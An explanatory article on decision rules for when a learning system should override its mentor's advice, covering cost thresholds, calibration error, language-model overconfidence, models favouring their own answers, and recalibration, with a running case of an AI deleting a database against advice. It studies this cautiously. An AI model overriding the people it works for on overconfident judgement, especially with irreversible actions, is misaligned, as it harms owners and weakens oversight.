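# When a learner that may be miscalibrated should override its mentor: robust and ambiguity-averse decision rules

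## When a learner should override its mentor if its probabilities are right

A *learner* is a system that chooses between following advice and acting on its own judgement. Its *mentor* is the adviser, a person or another system that usually knows better but can be wrong. The learner *defers* when it takes the action the mentor advises, and *overrides* when it is free to choose and takes its own preferred action instead. For example, a junior doctor who is free to set the dose overrides the consultant by setting a different dose from the one the consultant suggested. Overriding does not mean disabling supervision. The learner does better to override when the probability that the advice is wrong is above a certain level, called the *override threshold*.

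Pauker and Kassirer published the arithmetic behind the threshold in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the general version for machine learning, which is to estimate the probabilities and then choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applied it to language-model agents that either carry out their own decision or hand it to a human.

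All of this assumes that the learner's probability is correct. That probability often comes from a neural network, and it may be far off on unfamiliar inputs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a formal study of robots that learn what their owners want, describes the same problem. A robot whose model leaves out something its owner cares about obeys less than it should. Economists and statisticians have several rules for acting on probabilities they don't fully trust. These rules all adjust the threshold for overriding the mentor, but they disagree about how far to move it.

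### The price of each mistake

Suppose the mentor is either right or wrong, and let p be the probability that it is wrong. Overriding a wrong mentor gains the learner an amount G compared with deferring. Overriding a right one loses it an amount L, again compared with deferring. The expected gain from overriding is then

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive exactly when p exceeds

t* = L/(L + G).

This baseline threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so any threshold implies how much worse one error is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* applies this to medicine, where a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease implicitly judges a missed case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A learner that overrides only above 90% implicitly judges a wrongful override to be nine times worse than a wrongful deferral.

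The formula appears in several notations. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write Pauker and Kassirer's version with four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating and disease or no disease. The benefit B is what a sick patient gains from treatment, the harm H is what a healthy patient loses from it, and the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). With G for B and L for H, this is L/(L + G). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have an agent act when its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − c_ℓ/c_w, where c_ℓ is the labour cost of asking a human and c_w is the cost of acting wrongly. This is the same expression, with G equal to c_ℓ and L equal to c_w − c_ℓ. They assume the human is never wrong, but a mentor can be both wrong and expensive to ask.

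In medicine, a low probability of disease is usually enough to justify acting. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats an example for colorectal cancer in which missing the disease has utility −100, catching it −11, an unnecessary procedure −1 and a correct all-clear 0. Acting gains 89 if the patient has cancer and loses 1 if not, so the doctor should act once the probability of cancer is just over 1%. A learner whose overrides can do serious damage needs to be close to certain that it is right before overriding.

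### A running case

A mentor advises keeping an old database. The learner thinks nobody needs it and would prefer to delete it. Keeping a useless database causes a loss of one unit. Deleting a useful one causes a loss of nine units if a backup exists and 99 if none does.

| | Mentor right (database useful) | Mentor wrong (database useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Defer (keep) | 0 | −1 |
| Override (delete, backup exists) | −9 | 0 |
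| Override (delete, no backup) | −99 | 0 |

With a backup, G = 1 and L = 9, so t* = 0.9. Without one, L = 99 and t* = 0.99. The learner reports a probability of 0.93 that the mentor is wrong. If that figure is correct, deferring has an expected payoff of −0.93 in both cases. With a backup, overriding has an expected payoff of 0.07 × (−9) = −0.63, which is 0.30 better than deferring, so the learner should override. Without a backup, the larger L lowers the expected payoff of overriding to 0.07 × (−99) = −6.93, so the learner should defer and keep the database.

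As Elkan points out, multiplying every payoff by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the best decision, but the payoffs must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan's example of getting this wrong is a published table of costs for bank loans, which assigns a cost of one unit to refusing a good customer and none to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A comparable mistake with the database would be giving the learner +1 for the harm it avoided by deleting while still giving it −1 for the harm of keeping. This counts one unit twice, so G becomes 2 and the threshold drops to 9/11, or about 0.82. A learner with a probability of 0.85 then deletes a database it should have kept.

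The table also assumes only two possible actions, so the learner must be right whenever the mentor is wrong. With three or more actions, both can be wrong. For example, the correct action might be to archive the database, in which case deleting it also has a payoff of −9. If that happens in one of every twenty cases where the mentor is wrong, the average payoff of overriding a wrong mentor falls from 0 to −0.45, G falls to 0.55 and the threshold rises to 0.942. The learner, at 0.93, should then defer. Real systems have to account for this possibility, which the running case leaves out.

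The payoffs must also not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress this for diseases that doctors define by the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent. With a recurrent blood clot, for example, the clot enters the calculation both as a probability and as a harm. A learner could make a similar error by lowering L because it reasons that the mentor is probably wrong and so nobody will miss the database much. The same belief would then favour deletion through both p and L.

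A threshold of 0.99 is demanding when a conclusion depends on several premises. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that must decide whether to act on something it has heard. The assistant has to be right about whether the speech was meant for it, who spoke, and what they said. If it is 95% confident of each, it is only about 86% confident of all three, and its threshold for acting approaches 1 as wrong actions become more harmful. Similarly, a learner that relies on three independent premises to conclude that its mentor is wrong would need about 99.7% confidence in each to exceed 0.99.

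### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the cases to which it gives probability v, a share v turn out true. With calibrated forecasts, it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and the mentor is wrong in 93% of the cases where the learner reports 0.93. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, restate a known theorem that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody, whatever their payoffs, could do better by consistently replacing an action its forecasts recommend with another. For a perfectly calibrated learner, t* is the best threshold.

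A learner can be calibrated and still know little about individual cases. If it reported the mentor's overall error rate in every case, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never find a good occasion to override. The cases given a probability of 0.93 may likewise be a mixture of near-certainties and toss-ups. Calibration guarantees only that someone who sees nothing but the forecast can take it at face value.

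Real forecasters fall short of this, and two standard measures show by how much. Both group the cases by stated probability and take the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap. The following example uses an invented record of 1,000 past cases.

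| Stated probability that the mentor is wrong | Cases | Mentor actually wrong | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 93 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 180 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.13, or about 0.016, which most engineers would accept. The maximum calibration error is 0.13, and it occurs in the only group where the learner overrides its mentor.

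With a backup in place, the learner deletes the database in all 40 of those cases, expecting to come out 12 units ahead of deferring (40 × 0.30). But the mentor was right in eight of them, so the learner loses 72 units, when it would have lost 32 by deferring every time. It ends up 40 units worse off because it relied on a forecast whose average error was under two percentage points.

The errors lower down the table do no harm. At 0.70 the learner overstates the probability by five points, but both 0.70 and the true 0.65 are below 0.9, so it defers either way. An error matters only when the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but then even a small error can matter. If the learner reports 0.93, a true frequency of 0.89 is enough to make overriding a mistake. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) traces the problem to the fact that a tiny change in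 the forecasts can reverse the action. A measure of error that changes smoothly with the forecasts can therefore miss the damage.

If the true probability r that the mentor is wrong is below t*, each override loses (L + G)(t* − r) on average. For the 40 cases above, that is 10 × (0.90 − 0.80), or one unit per override. In the irreversible version, the multiplier is 100. Rothblum and Yona give an example that fits this formula exactly, in which a predictor always gives a probability of 1, the true frequency is 1 − α, and the threshold is one step below 1 on a grid of m steps. Acting on the prediction then gains 1 − αm on average compared with not acting. With α = 0.05 and a grid of hundredths, the threshold is 0.99, and each override loses four units on average because the prediction is five percentage points too high.

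Consistent bias has the same effect as using the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overstates its probabilities by μ acts as if its threshold were t* − μ. For example, a learner that always overstates its probabilities by five percentage points and applies a threshold of 0.9 will override whenever the true probability is at least 0.85.

A small expected calibration error puts some limit on the damage. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the average loss from taking a forecast at face value, compared with the best possible use of the same forecast, is at most the expected calibration error when L and G are scaled to add up to 1. In the original units, the limit is the expected calibration error multiplied by L + G. For the invented record with a backup, the limit is 0.16 units per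 case and the actual loss is 0.04, which fits the description of this error measure in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) as only a loose upper bound. Without a backup, where mistakes are irreversible and a guarantee would be most useful, the limit is 1.6 units per case, about five times the 0.31 that a learner would lose by always following its mentor's advice.

### Why a high threshold is hard to check

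The obvious remedy is to check calibration near t* itself, but that is where the learner has the fewest records. A good mentor is usually right, so a discerning learner rarely has reason to report a probability of 0.9 or more. In the invented record, it does so in 4% of cases. Rothblum and Yona found the same problem in data from two trials on traumatic brain injury, with 2,159 patients of whom 23% had died by six months. Their model was well calibrated overall, but few patients had a high predicted risk, and the calibration error was larger among them.

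Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure called the cutoff calibration error. It sums the signed errors within each interval of forecasts, divides each sum by the total number of cases, and takes the largest result in magnitude. If the cutoff calibration error is at most δ, the average error above a threshold is at most δ divided by the share of forecasts above it. So even when δ is only 0.01, the average error above the threshold can be as large as 0.25 if 4% of forecasts lie there.

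Raising the threshold also increases the evidence the learner needs to check its calibration. Suppose the learner reviews the cases in which it was most confident and finds that the mentor was wrong every time. If the cases are independent, it needs 29 of them to rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true frequency of mentor error of 0.9 or less. To rule out 0.99 or less, it needs 299. That is about ten times as many cases, and they must come from a narrower range of probabilities that contains fewer cases.

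The table also makes the learner's calibration look easier to check than it usually is, because the learner uses only five values. A network typically reports a number like 0.9314, which it may never produce again, and one outcome is not enough to estimate a frequency. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the naive check can fail on any finite sample. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, it gives a value of 1/9 or more for a particular decision-based measure of calibration error, when the true value is zero. In practice people sort forecasts into bins, which works, but the result then describes the bin rather than the individual forecasts. A bin from 0.90 to 1.00 contains forecasts on both sides of 0.99.

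### Risk and ambiguity

A learner's probability of 0.93 may rest on thousands of similar cases, or it may come from a network facing an input unlike any in its records. Economists call the first situation *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and the second *ambiguity*, where it is unclear which probabilities are correct. The standard illustration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when the prize is for red, and they still prefer it when the same prize is for black. No single probability can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one.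 Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, by an orderly rule, and have no wish to change when someone shows them the axioms they are breaking.

This is different from *risk aversion*, which belongs in the payoffs. Suppose the −9 in the table stands for money, and the owner of the database regards losing nine units as fourteen times as bad as losing one. Then the right entry is −14, the threshold becomes 14/15, about 0.933, and the learner should defer at 0.93. It should defer however good the evidence for the 0.93 is, because the owner's dislike of large losses doesn't depend on where the probability came from.

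*Ambiguity aversion* concerns the probability. An ambiguity-averse learner with the original payoffs could override on a 0.93 backed by thousands of cases and defer on a doubtful 0.93. To do so, it must represent its doubt, such as by using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Raising L is a poor substitute. If a designer enters −14 because they distrust the network, the learner will defer on the doubtful 0.93, but it will also defer on the well-supported one, where overriding was the better choice.

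## How overconfident neural networks are, and when

How far a learner should distrust its own probabilities depends on how wrong such probabilities usually are. The best-known study of this in neural networks, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), found that the large networks of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but less well calibrated, and were usually overconfident. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested networks under *distribution shift*, where the inputs differ from the training data. Calibration worsened as the shift grew, even for networks whose probabilities the researchers had corrected on the original data.

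Recent experiments, mostly on language models, still show overconfidence more often than underconfidence. But the reported calibration errors range from about two percentage points to more than ninety, so a designer can't use one typical figure everywhere.

### Confidence that barely changes

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it computes internally for possible answers or, when asked, by stating a percentage. Either figure can stay high no matter how badly the model performs.

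Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a fairly small open model, on easy science questions (ARC-Easy). They tested it on those questions and three other sets, using its internal probabilities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a larger model on maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers and formatting, and asked it to state its confidence. They tested it on maths, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and very difficult factual questions (SimpleQA).

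| Model | Test | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, tuned on ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 0.928 | 0.065 | 0.993 |
| | SciQ (science) | 0.924 | 0.067 | 0.991 |
| | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.798 | 0.183 | 0.981 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.721 | 0.254 | 0.975 |
| 30B model, rewarded for correct maths | Maths | 0.833 | 0.162 | 0.995 |
| | GPQA | 0.599 | 0.400 | 0.999 |
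| | TriviaQA | 0.574 | 0.418 | 0.992 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.051 | 0.942 | 0.993 |

The last column is each model's average confidence, if nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. It stays between 0.975 and 0.999 while accuracy falls from 93% to 5%. Because confidence was always close to 1, the calibration error was roughly the share of questions the model got wrong.

Such a model is more overconfident on unfamiliar data mainly because it makes more mistakes there. The results of Xie and colleagues help separate the effect of the shift in data from that of harder questions. The same model's error on ARC-Challenge was 0.183 after tuning on ARC-Easy and still 0.172 after tuning on ARC-Challenge itself, which involves no shift. On SciQ, the corresponding figures were 0.067 and 0.064. Harder questions therefore account for nearly all of the increase, and the shift adds about one percentage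 point at most. A designer who checks only whether an input resembles the training data will miss many cases of overconfidence, because hard questions from a familiar source also cause it.

Training also affects calibration. In several image and language models, Xie and colleagues found that calibration was best early in training and then deteriorated, while accuracy improved only slightly. Finlay and colleagues found a larger accuracy gain when they rewarded their 30B model for correct answers. Its accuracy on maths rose from 75% to 83%, but its calibration error rose from 0.137 to 0.162 on maths and from 0.298 to 0.418 on TriviaQA.

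### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Larger commercial models adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the question, but not by enough. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

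That average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. On SciQ and on reading questions from the SAT, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The models may have seen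 the life tables in training, and guessing lifespans is an unusual task, but the pattern matches the other question sets.

People make the same errors, probably for a statistical reason. Confidence that follows difficulty only loosely stays too close to its average, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.025, and Claude Haiku 3 the highest, at 0.267. The reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and scored 54.2%. So a neural network's stated confidence can be accurate, at least on a task where the difficulty is clear from the question.

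Stated confidence can also be too coarse to use with a high threshold. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61.1% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five percentage points. A model that reports only multiples of five can pass the 0.99 threshold for deleting a database with no backup only by reporting 100%.

Because overconfidence rises with difficulty, a learner's average overconfidence probably understates how overconfident it is when it considers overriding its mentor. It has a reason to override only when the two disagree, and two competent judges probably disagree more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

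### A bias towards one's own answers

A learner deciding whether to override its mentor has to compare its own answer with the mentor's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models judge the same answer differently depending on whose it appears to be.

They used six open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each comes in a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. The main test was MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

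The first experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the six models, using the probabilities they gave to the four options. The average expected calibration error was 0.062 for the base versions and 0.220 for the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 |
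| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models without the chat format to separate the effect of tuning from that of the format. Tuning accounted for 13.1 percentage points of the average increase and the chat format for another 2.7. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the format raised it by 1.1. The error figures include the model's confidence in all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with errors based only on the chosen answer.

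The second experiment changed only who appeared to have given the answer to a question. The answer was either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. For each of the four answer options, the researchers measured the model's confidence that it was correct. They used three methods: reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "true", asking for a percentage, and asking for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

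| Method | Average rise in confidence when the answer appears to be the model's own | Average rise in expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Verbal phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The answer was identical in both versions, so its content can't explain the rise in confidence. The model also had no better evidence for answers in its own turn, since the researchers put all four options there, right and wrong. It gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were in the user's message, but up to 60% when they were in its own turn.

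The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. The bias also appeared on school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and a version of MMLU without options, with average rises of 7.5 to 19.6 points. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, the rises on MMLU were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues caution that the bias may be larger or smaller in other commercial models, which companies train differently.

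With only two options, as in the database example, a learner that overstates its chance of being right also overstates its mentor's chance of being wrong. This has the same effect as lowering its threshold. If the learner's confidence were 15.8 points too high, its threshold of 0.9 would act like one of about 0.74. At 26.8 points too high, as with the verbal method, it would act like one of about 0.63.

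These figures could understate the models' overconfidence, because they measure only the difference between the two framings, and the models were still overconfident when the answer came from the user. Since only one of the four options is correct, a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, for answers in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's own turn.

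The direction of the error therefore depends on which probability the learner estimates. Suppose it estimates a 0.93 probability that its own plan to delete the database is right and, separately, a 0.35 probability that the mentor's advice to keep it is right. The first estimate implies a 0.93 probability that the mentor is wrong, so the learner overrides, while the second implies only 0.65, so the learner defers. The two estimates should add up to 1 but add up to 1.28, so at least one must be too high, even if nobody ever learns whether the database was useful.

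The second question, about the mentor, can also produce errors. Michael and colleagues asked their models to judge ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and the models tended to be too confident that the answers were right. A learner with that fault would trust bad advice too readily. Using only this question would therefore replace a bias towards overriding the mentor with a bias towards deferring.

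Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the calibration error for every combination of model and method, though sometimes only slightly, and it needs no retraining. A designer could also present both the learner's plan and the mentor's advice as proposals from unnamed people.

The study did not test decisions to override a mentor. The models answered factual questions with nothing at stake, and no adviser disagreed with them. The user's message contained the answer, but nobody vouched for it. A mentor who says "keep the database, I'm sure we need it" might have more influence, since language models are also known to agree with what users say they believe (*sycophancy*). The experiment found no sign that sycophancy dominates when a model rates a plainly presented answer. It is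 not known whether sycophancy would outweigh a model's bias towards its own answer in a real disagreement.

### What recalibration repairs

If a network is consistently overconfident, its designer can correct the overconfidence. The most common method is *temperature scaling*. A network computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The designer chooses the τ that gives the probabilities that best fit a set of cases with known outcomes.

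With two possible answers, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/τ) ln(p/(1 − p)).

A single temperature can't correct all the reports in the previous section's invented record of 1,000 cases. When the learner reported 0.93, the mentor was wrong in only 80% of cases, while reports of 0.10 and 0.30 were nearly right. Fitting one temperature to the whole record by the usual method, maximum likelihood, gives τ ≈ 1.12. This lowers 0.93 to 0.91, which is still above the threshold of 0.9, so the learner goes on deleting databases it should keep. The 40 cases in which the learner overrides have little influence on the fit. Turning 0.93 into 0.80 would take τ ≈ 1.87, but that would also turn 0.10 into 0.24, when the true frequency is 0.11.

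Temperature scaling can also fail on unfamiliar data, because it uses only the network's scores and ignores where the case came from. With τ = 1.87, a report of 0.93 always becomes 0.80. If the mentor is wrong in only 60% of such cases at a new company, 0.80 is still much too high. If the new cases are easy and the mentor is wrong in 97% of them, the correction turns a small understatement into a large one, and the learner defers when it should override. If the mentor is wrong in 40% of them, no temperature can lower the report to 0.40, because dividing the scores by a positive number cannot move a probability across 0.5.

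Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this failure in four open models tuned to human preferences. They tested each model on multiple-choice questions, both with fitting data from the same collection of questions as the test and with fitting data from Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the expected calibration error for the answer each model chose.

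| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on other data | Temperature fitted on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting the temperature on similar data worked well for all four models. Fitting it on other data made two of them worse than no correction, and in Mistral it removed only about a fifth of the error. In OLMo, though, it worked almost as well as fitting on similar data. Without outcomes from the new setting, a designer couldn't have predicted which result they would get.

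Jin and colleagues suggest that a single temperature is too crude, that adjusting probabilities after training does not fix the model's underlying faults, and that the temperature overfits the data used to choose it. They propose adjusting the model during training instead, which reduced the error under shift to between 0.038 and 0.105 in all four models. They chose these models for their poor calibration and were promoting an alternative to temperature scaling, so their results show that temperature scaling can fail badly but not how often it does.

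More flexible corrections can fail in the same way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) studied nine open reasoning models. It used *isotonic regression*, which can change the stated probabilities in any way that preserves their order. The method doesn't need known outcomes. Instead, it samples two answers to each question and learns how often they agree at each level of confidence. When the questions used for fitting and testing came from the same source, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069, close to the 0.051 of a similar method that used known outcomes.

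The results were mixed when the correction came from one set of questions and was tested on another. It reduced the error from 0.135 to 0.081 when the two sets were maths problems in different languages, and from 0.290 to 0.180 between sets of general and science questions. But it increased the error from 0.101 to 0.140 between two other sets of maths problems. Zollo and colleagues think the relation between the model's probabilities and the consistency of its answers changes from one dataset to the next.

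A second version, which predicts agreement from the model's internal state as it finishes its answer, did better. It reduced the error in all three kinds of shift, though only from 0.101 to 0.095 in maths. It uses more information than the stated probability, so it can treat two answers with a stated probability of 0.93 differently. Both versions have a weakness that matters for overriding. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time agrees with itself perfectly, so a learner's firm but mistaken belief would receive a high probability.

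### Training a model to predict its own success

A designer can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. Finlay and colleagues asked a 7B and a 30B model for a confidence estimate before starting a problem and another after answering it. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was correct. An agent faces similar questions when it decides whether to take on a task and then whether to act on the result.

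For the second estimate, the 30B model had an error of 0.022 on maths after training. Without any further training it scored 0.025 on GPQA, down from 0.248 before calibration training, so calibration can carry over to a new subject. The error was 0.111 on TriviaQA and still 0.399 on SimpleQA, where about 5% of the answers were correct. The maths error is probably slightly too low, because the researchers used the same maths questions to choose which version of the model to report. They didn't use the other three sets of questions for this.

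The reasons for the difference aren't certain, but the accuracy figures suggest one. The model answered 58% of the GPQA questions and 57% of the trivia questions correctly, and it had trained on many problems of similar difficulty, solving most but not all of them. It had little experience of failing 95% of the time, as it did on SimpleQA. Its confidence there was much lower than that of the model rewarded only for correct maths, but still far too high.

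Finlay and colleagues also produced a model that was well calibrated but uninformative. When they trained the 30B model to give only the first estimate, its calibration error on maths was 0.023, but it gave nearly the same estimate for every problem and was hardly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

None of these experiments tested agents on long tasks, where mistakes can accumulate over many steps, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The measurements are therefore better evidence that a newer system will tend to be overconfident than of how overconfident it will be.

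### Correcting the bias before drawing an error band

Rules for acting on doubtful probabilities often start from an *error band*, a range in which the true probability may lie, usually the stated probability plus or minus some amount ε. These measurements have two consequences for how a designer should set this band.

Any known bias should be removed first. When the learner reports 0.93 in the invented record, the best single estimate is the observed frequency, 0.80. That estimate rests on only 40 cases, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.65 to just under 0.90. The interval describes the uncertainty that remains after the correction, and 0.93 lies outside it.

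A designer who kept 0.93 as the centre would need ε = 0.28 to reach down to 0.65. The band would then also extend up to 1, where the mentor is always wrong in such cases, which the record rules out. This would not affect a cautious rule that uses only the lower end, but a rule that also counts what the learner loses by deferring would include a gain from overriding that the evidence contradicts. Replacing 0.93 with 0.80 and still subtracting the full 0.28 would be the opposite mistake, because it counts the same bias twice.

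The designer can correct part of the learner's miscalibration without knowing any outcomes. One check is to ask for the learner's confidence in the same answer twice, presenting it once as the learner's own and once as someone else's, and measure the difference. Another is to see whether the learner's confidence in competing answers adds up to 1. Each check can expose a bias before the learner has overridden anyone, though neither reveals the true probability.

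The other consequence is that the band can be asymmetric. The interval given earlier extends 0.15 below the corrected estimate of 0.80 and a little under 0.10 above it. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so an estimate near 1 has more room below it than above.

Difficulty can make the band even more lopsided. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that models overstated their chances of being right by about 25 points on the hardest questions and understated them by about 12 on the easiest. If the learner faces a kind of database it has never seen, and there are signs that the case is hard, the designer has good reason to lower the bottom of the band from 0.65 to, say, 0.50, but no reason to raise the top. If the case is unusually easy, the learner may be underconfident, and the band should extend further up. Using the same ε for every case would make the learner too ready to override its mentor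 on hard questions and too reluctant on easy ones.

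## Replacing one probability with a set of probabilities

An error band replaces the learner's single probability with a range. A *credal set* generalizes this to a set of probability distributions, all of which the learner treats as possible. If the learner can't tell from the evidence whether the mentor is wrong with probability 0.85 or 0.95, it keeps both values instead of averaging them to 0.90.

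The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. For a closed credal set Q and an event A,

lower(A) = min p(A) and upper(A) = max p(A), over all p in Q.

The two are linked, since the lower probability that the mentor is wrong equals one minus the upper probability that it is right.

### Why an interval is enough for one event

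When only two outcomes are possible, a distribution is a single number p, the probability that the mentor is wrong. A credal set is then a set of numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers usually assume the set is *closed*, meaning it includes its own limits, and *convex*, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the definition does not require convexity.

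If a is the smallest number in a closed convex set and b is the largest, the set is the whole interval from a to b, because a convex set contains every mixture wa + (1 − w)b with w between 0 and 1. Assuming convexity matters little here, because the expected gain from overriding, pG − (1 − p)L, is linear in p. Its lowest and highest values are at a and b whether or not the set includes the numbers in between.

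With more than two outcomes, this no longer works. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, point out that different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities. Suppose archiving the database might also be the right action, and that if it is, deleting the database brings a loss of nine units and keeping it a loss of one. One model gives a probability of 0 that keeping is right, 0.89 that deleting is and 0.11 that archiving is. Another gives 0.08, 0.92 and 0. The expected loss from deleting is lower than that from keeping by 0.01 units under the first model, by 0.20 under the second, and by an amount between these under any mixture of the two. A learner that stores only the range for each outcome must also allow probabilities of 0.08, 0.89 and 0.03, under which the expected loss from deleting is 0.07 units higher than that from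 keeping. The running case has only two outcomes, so it avoids this problem.

An interval for the mentor's error rate can also mean either that the rate is the same everywhere but unknown, or that it differs from one company to the next. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) contrasts a coin whose bias nobody knows with a series of coins that have different biases. More records will narrow the interval if the rate is the same everywhere, but if it differs and the learner can't tell which company it is dealing with, the interval stays wide however many records there are.

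### A band around the forecast

The simplest set is the error band around a stated probability v, which runs from v − ε to v + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. This assumes that the real error is at most ε.

The expected calibration error is a bad choice for ε because it is an average over all forecasts. In the invented record of 1,000 cases it is 0.016, which turns a report of 0.93 into an interval from 0.914 to 0.946. That interval is above the threshold of 0.9, but the mentor was wrong in only 80% of the cases with that report. The maximum calibration error, 0.13, gives an interval from 0.80 to 1, which just includes the observed frequency. Neither choice protects against distribution shift unless the designer has guessed how much larger the error will become.

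A designer can also set the width by how far the forecasts can move and still fit past data. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, do this with *relative likelihood*, which is the probability a model gives to the outcomes that occurred, divided by the probability the best-fitting model gives to them. A model counts as plausible if this ratio is at least some chosen α. Their method adds the same number t to a trained network's score for one outcome in every past case, and finds the smallest and largest t that keep the ratio at or above α. Applying these two shifts to a new case gives the ends of its interval. The method requires no retraining, so a designer can use it on large models that would be impractical to train several times.

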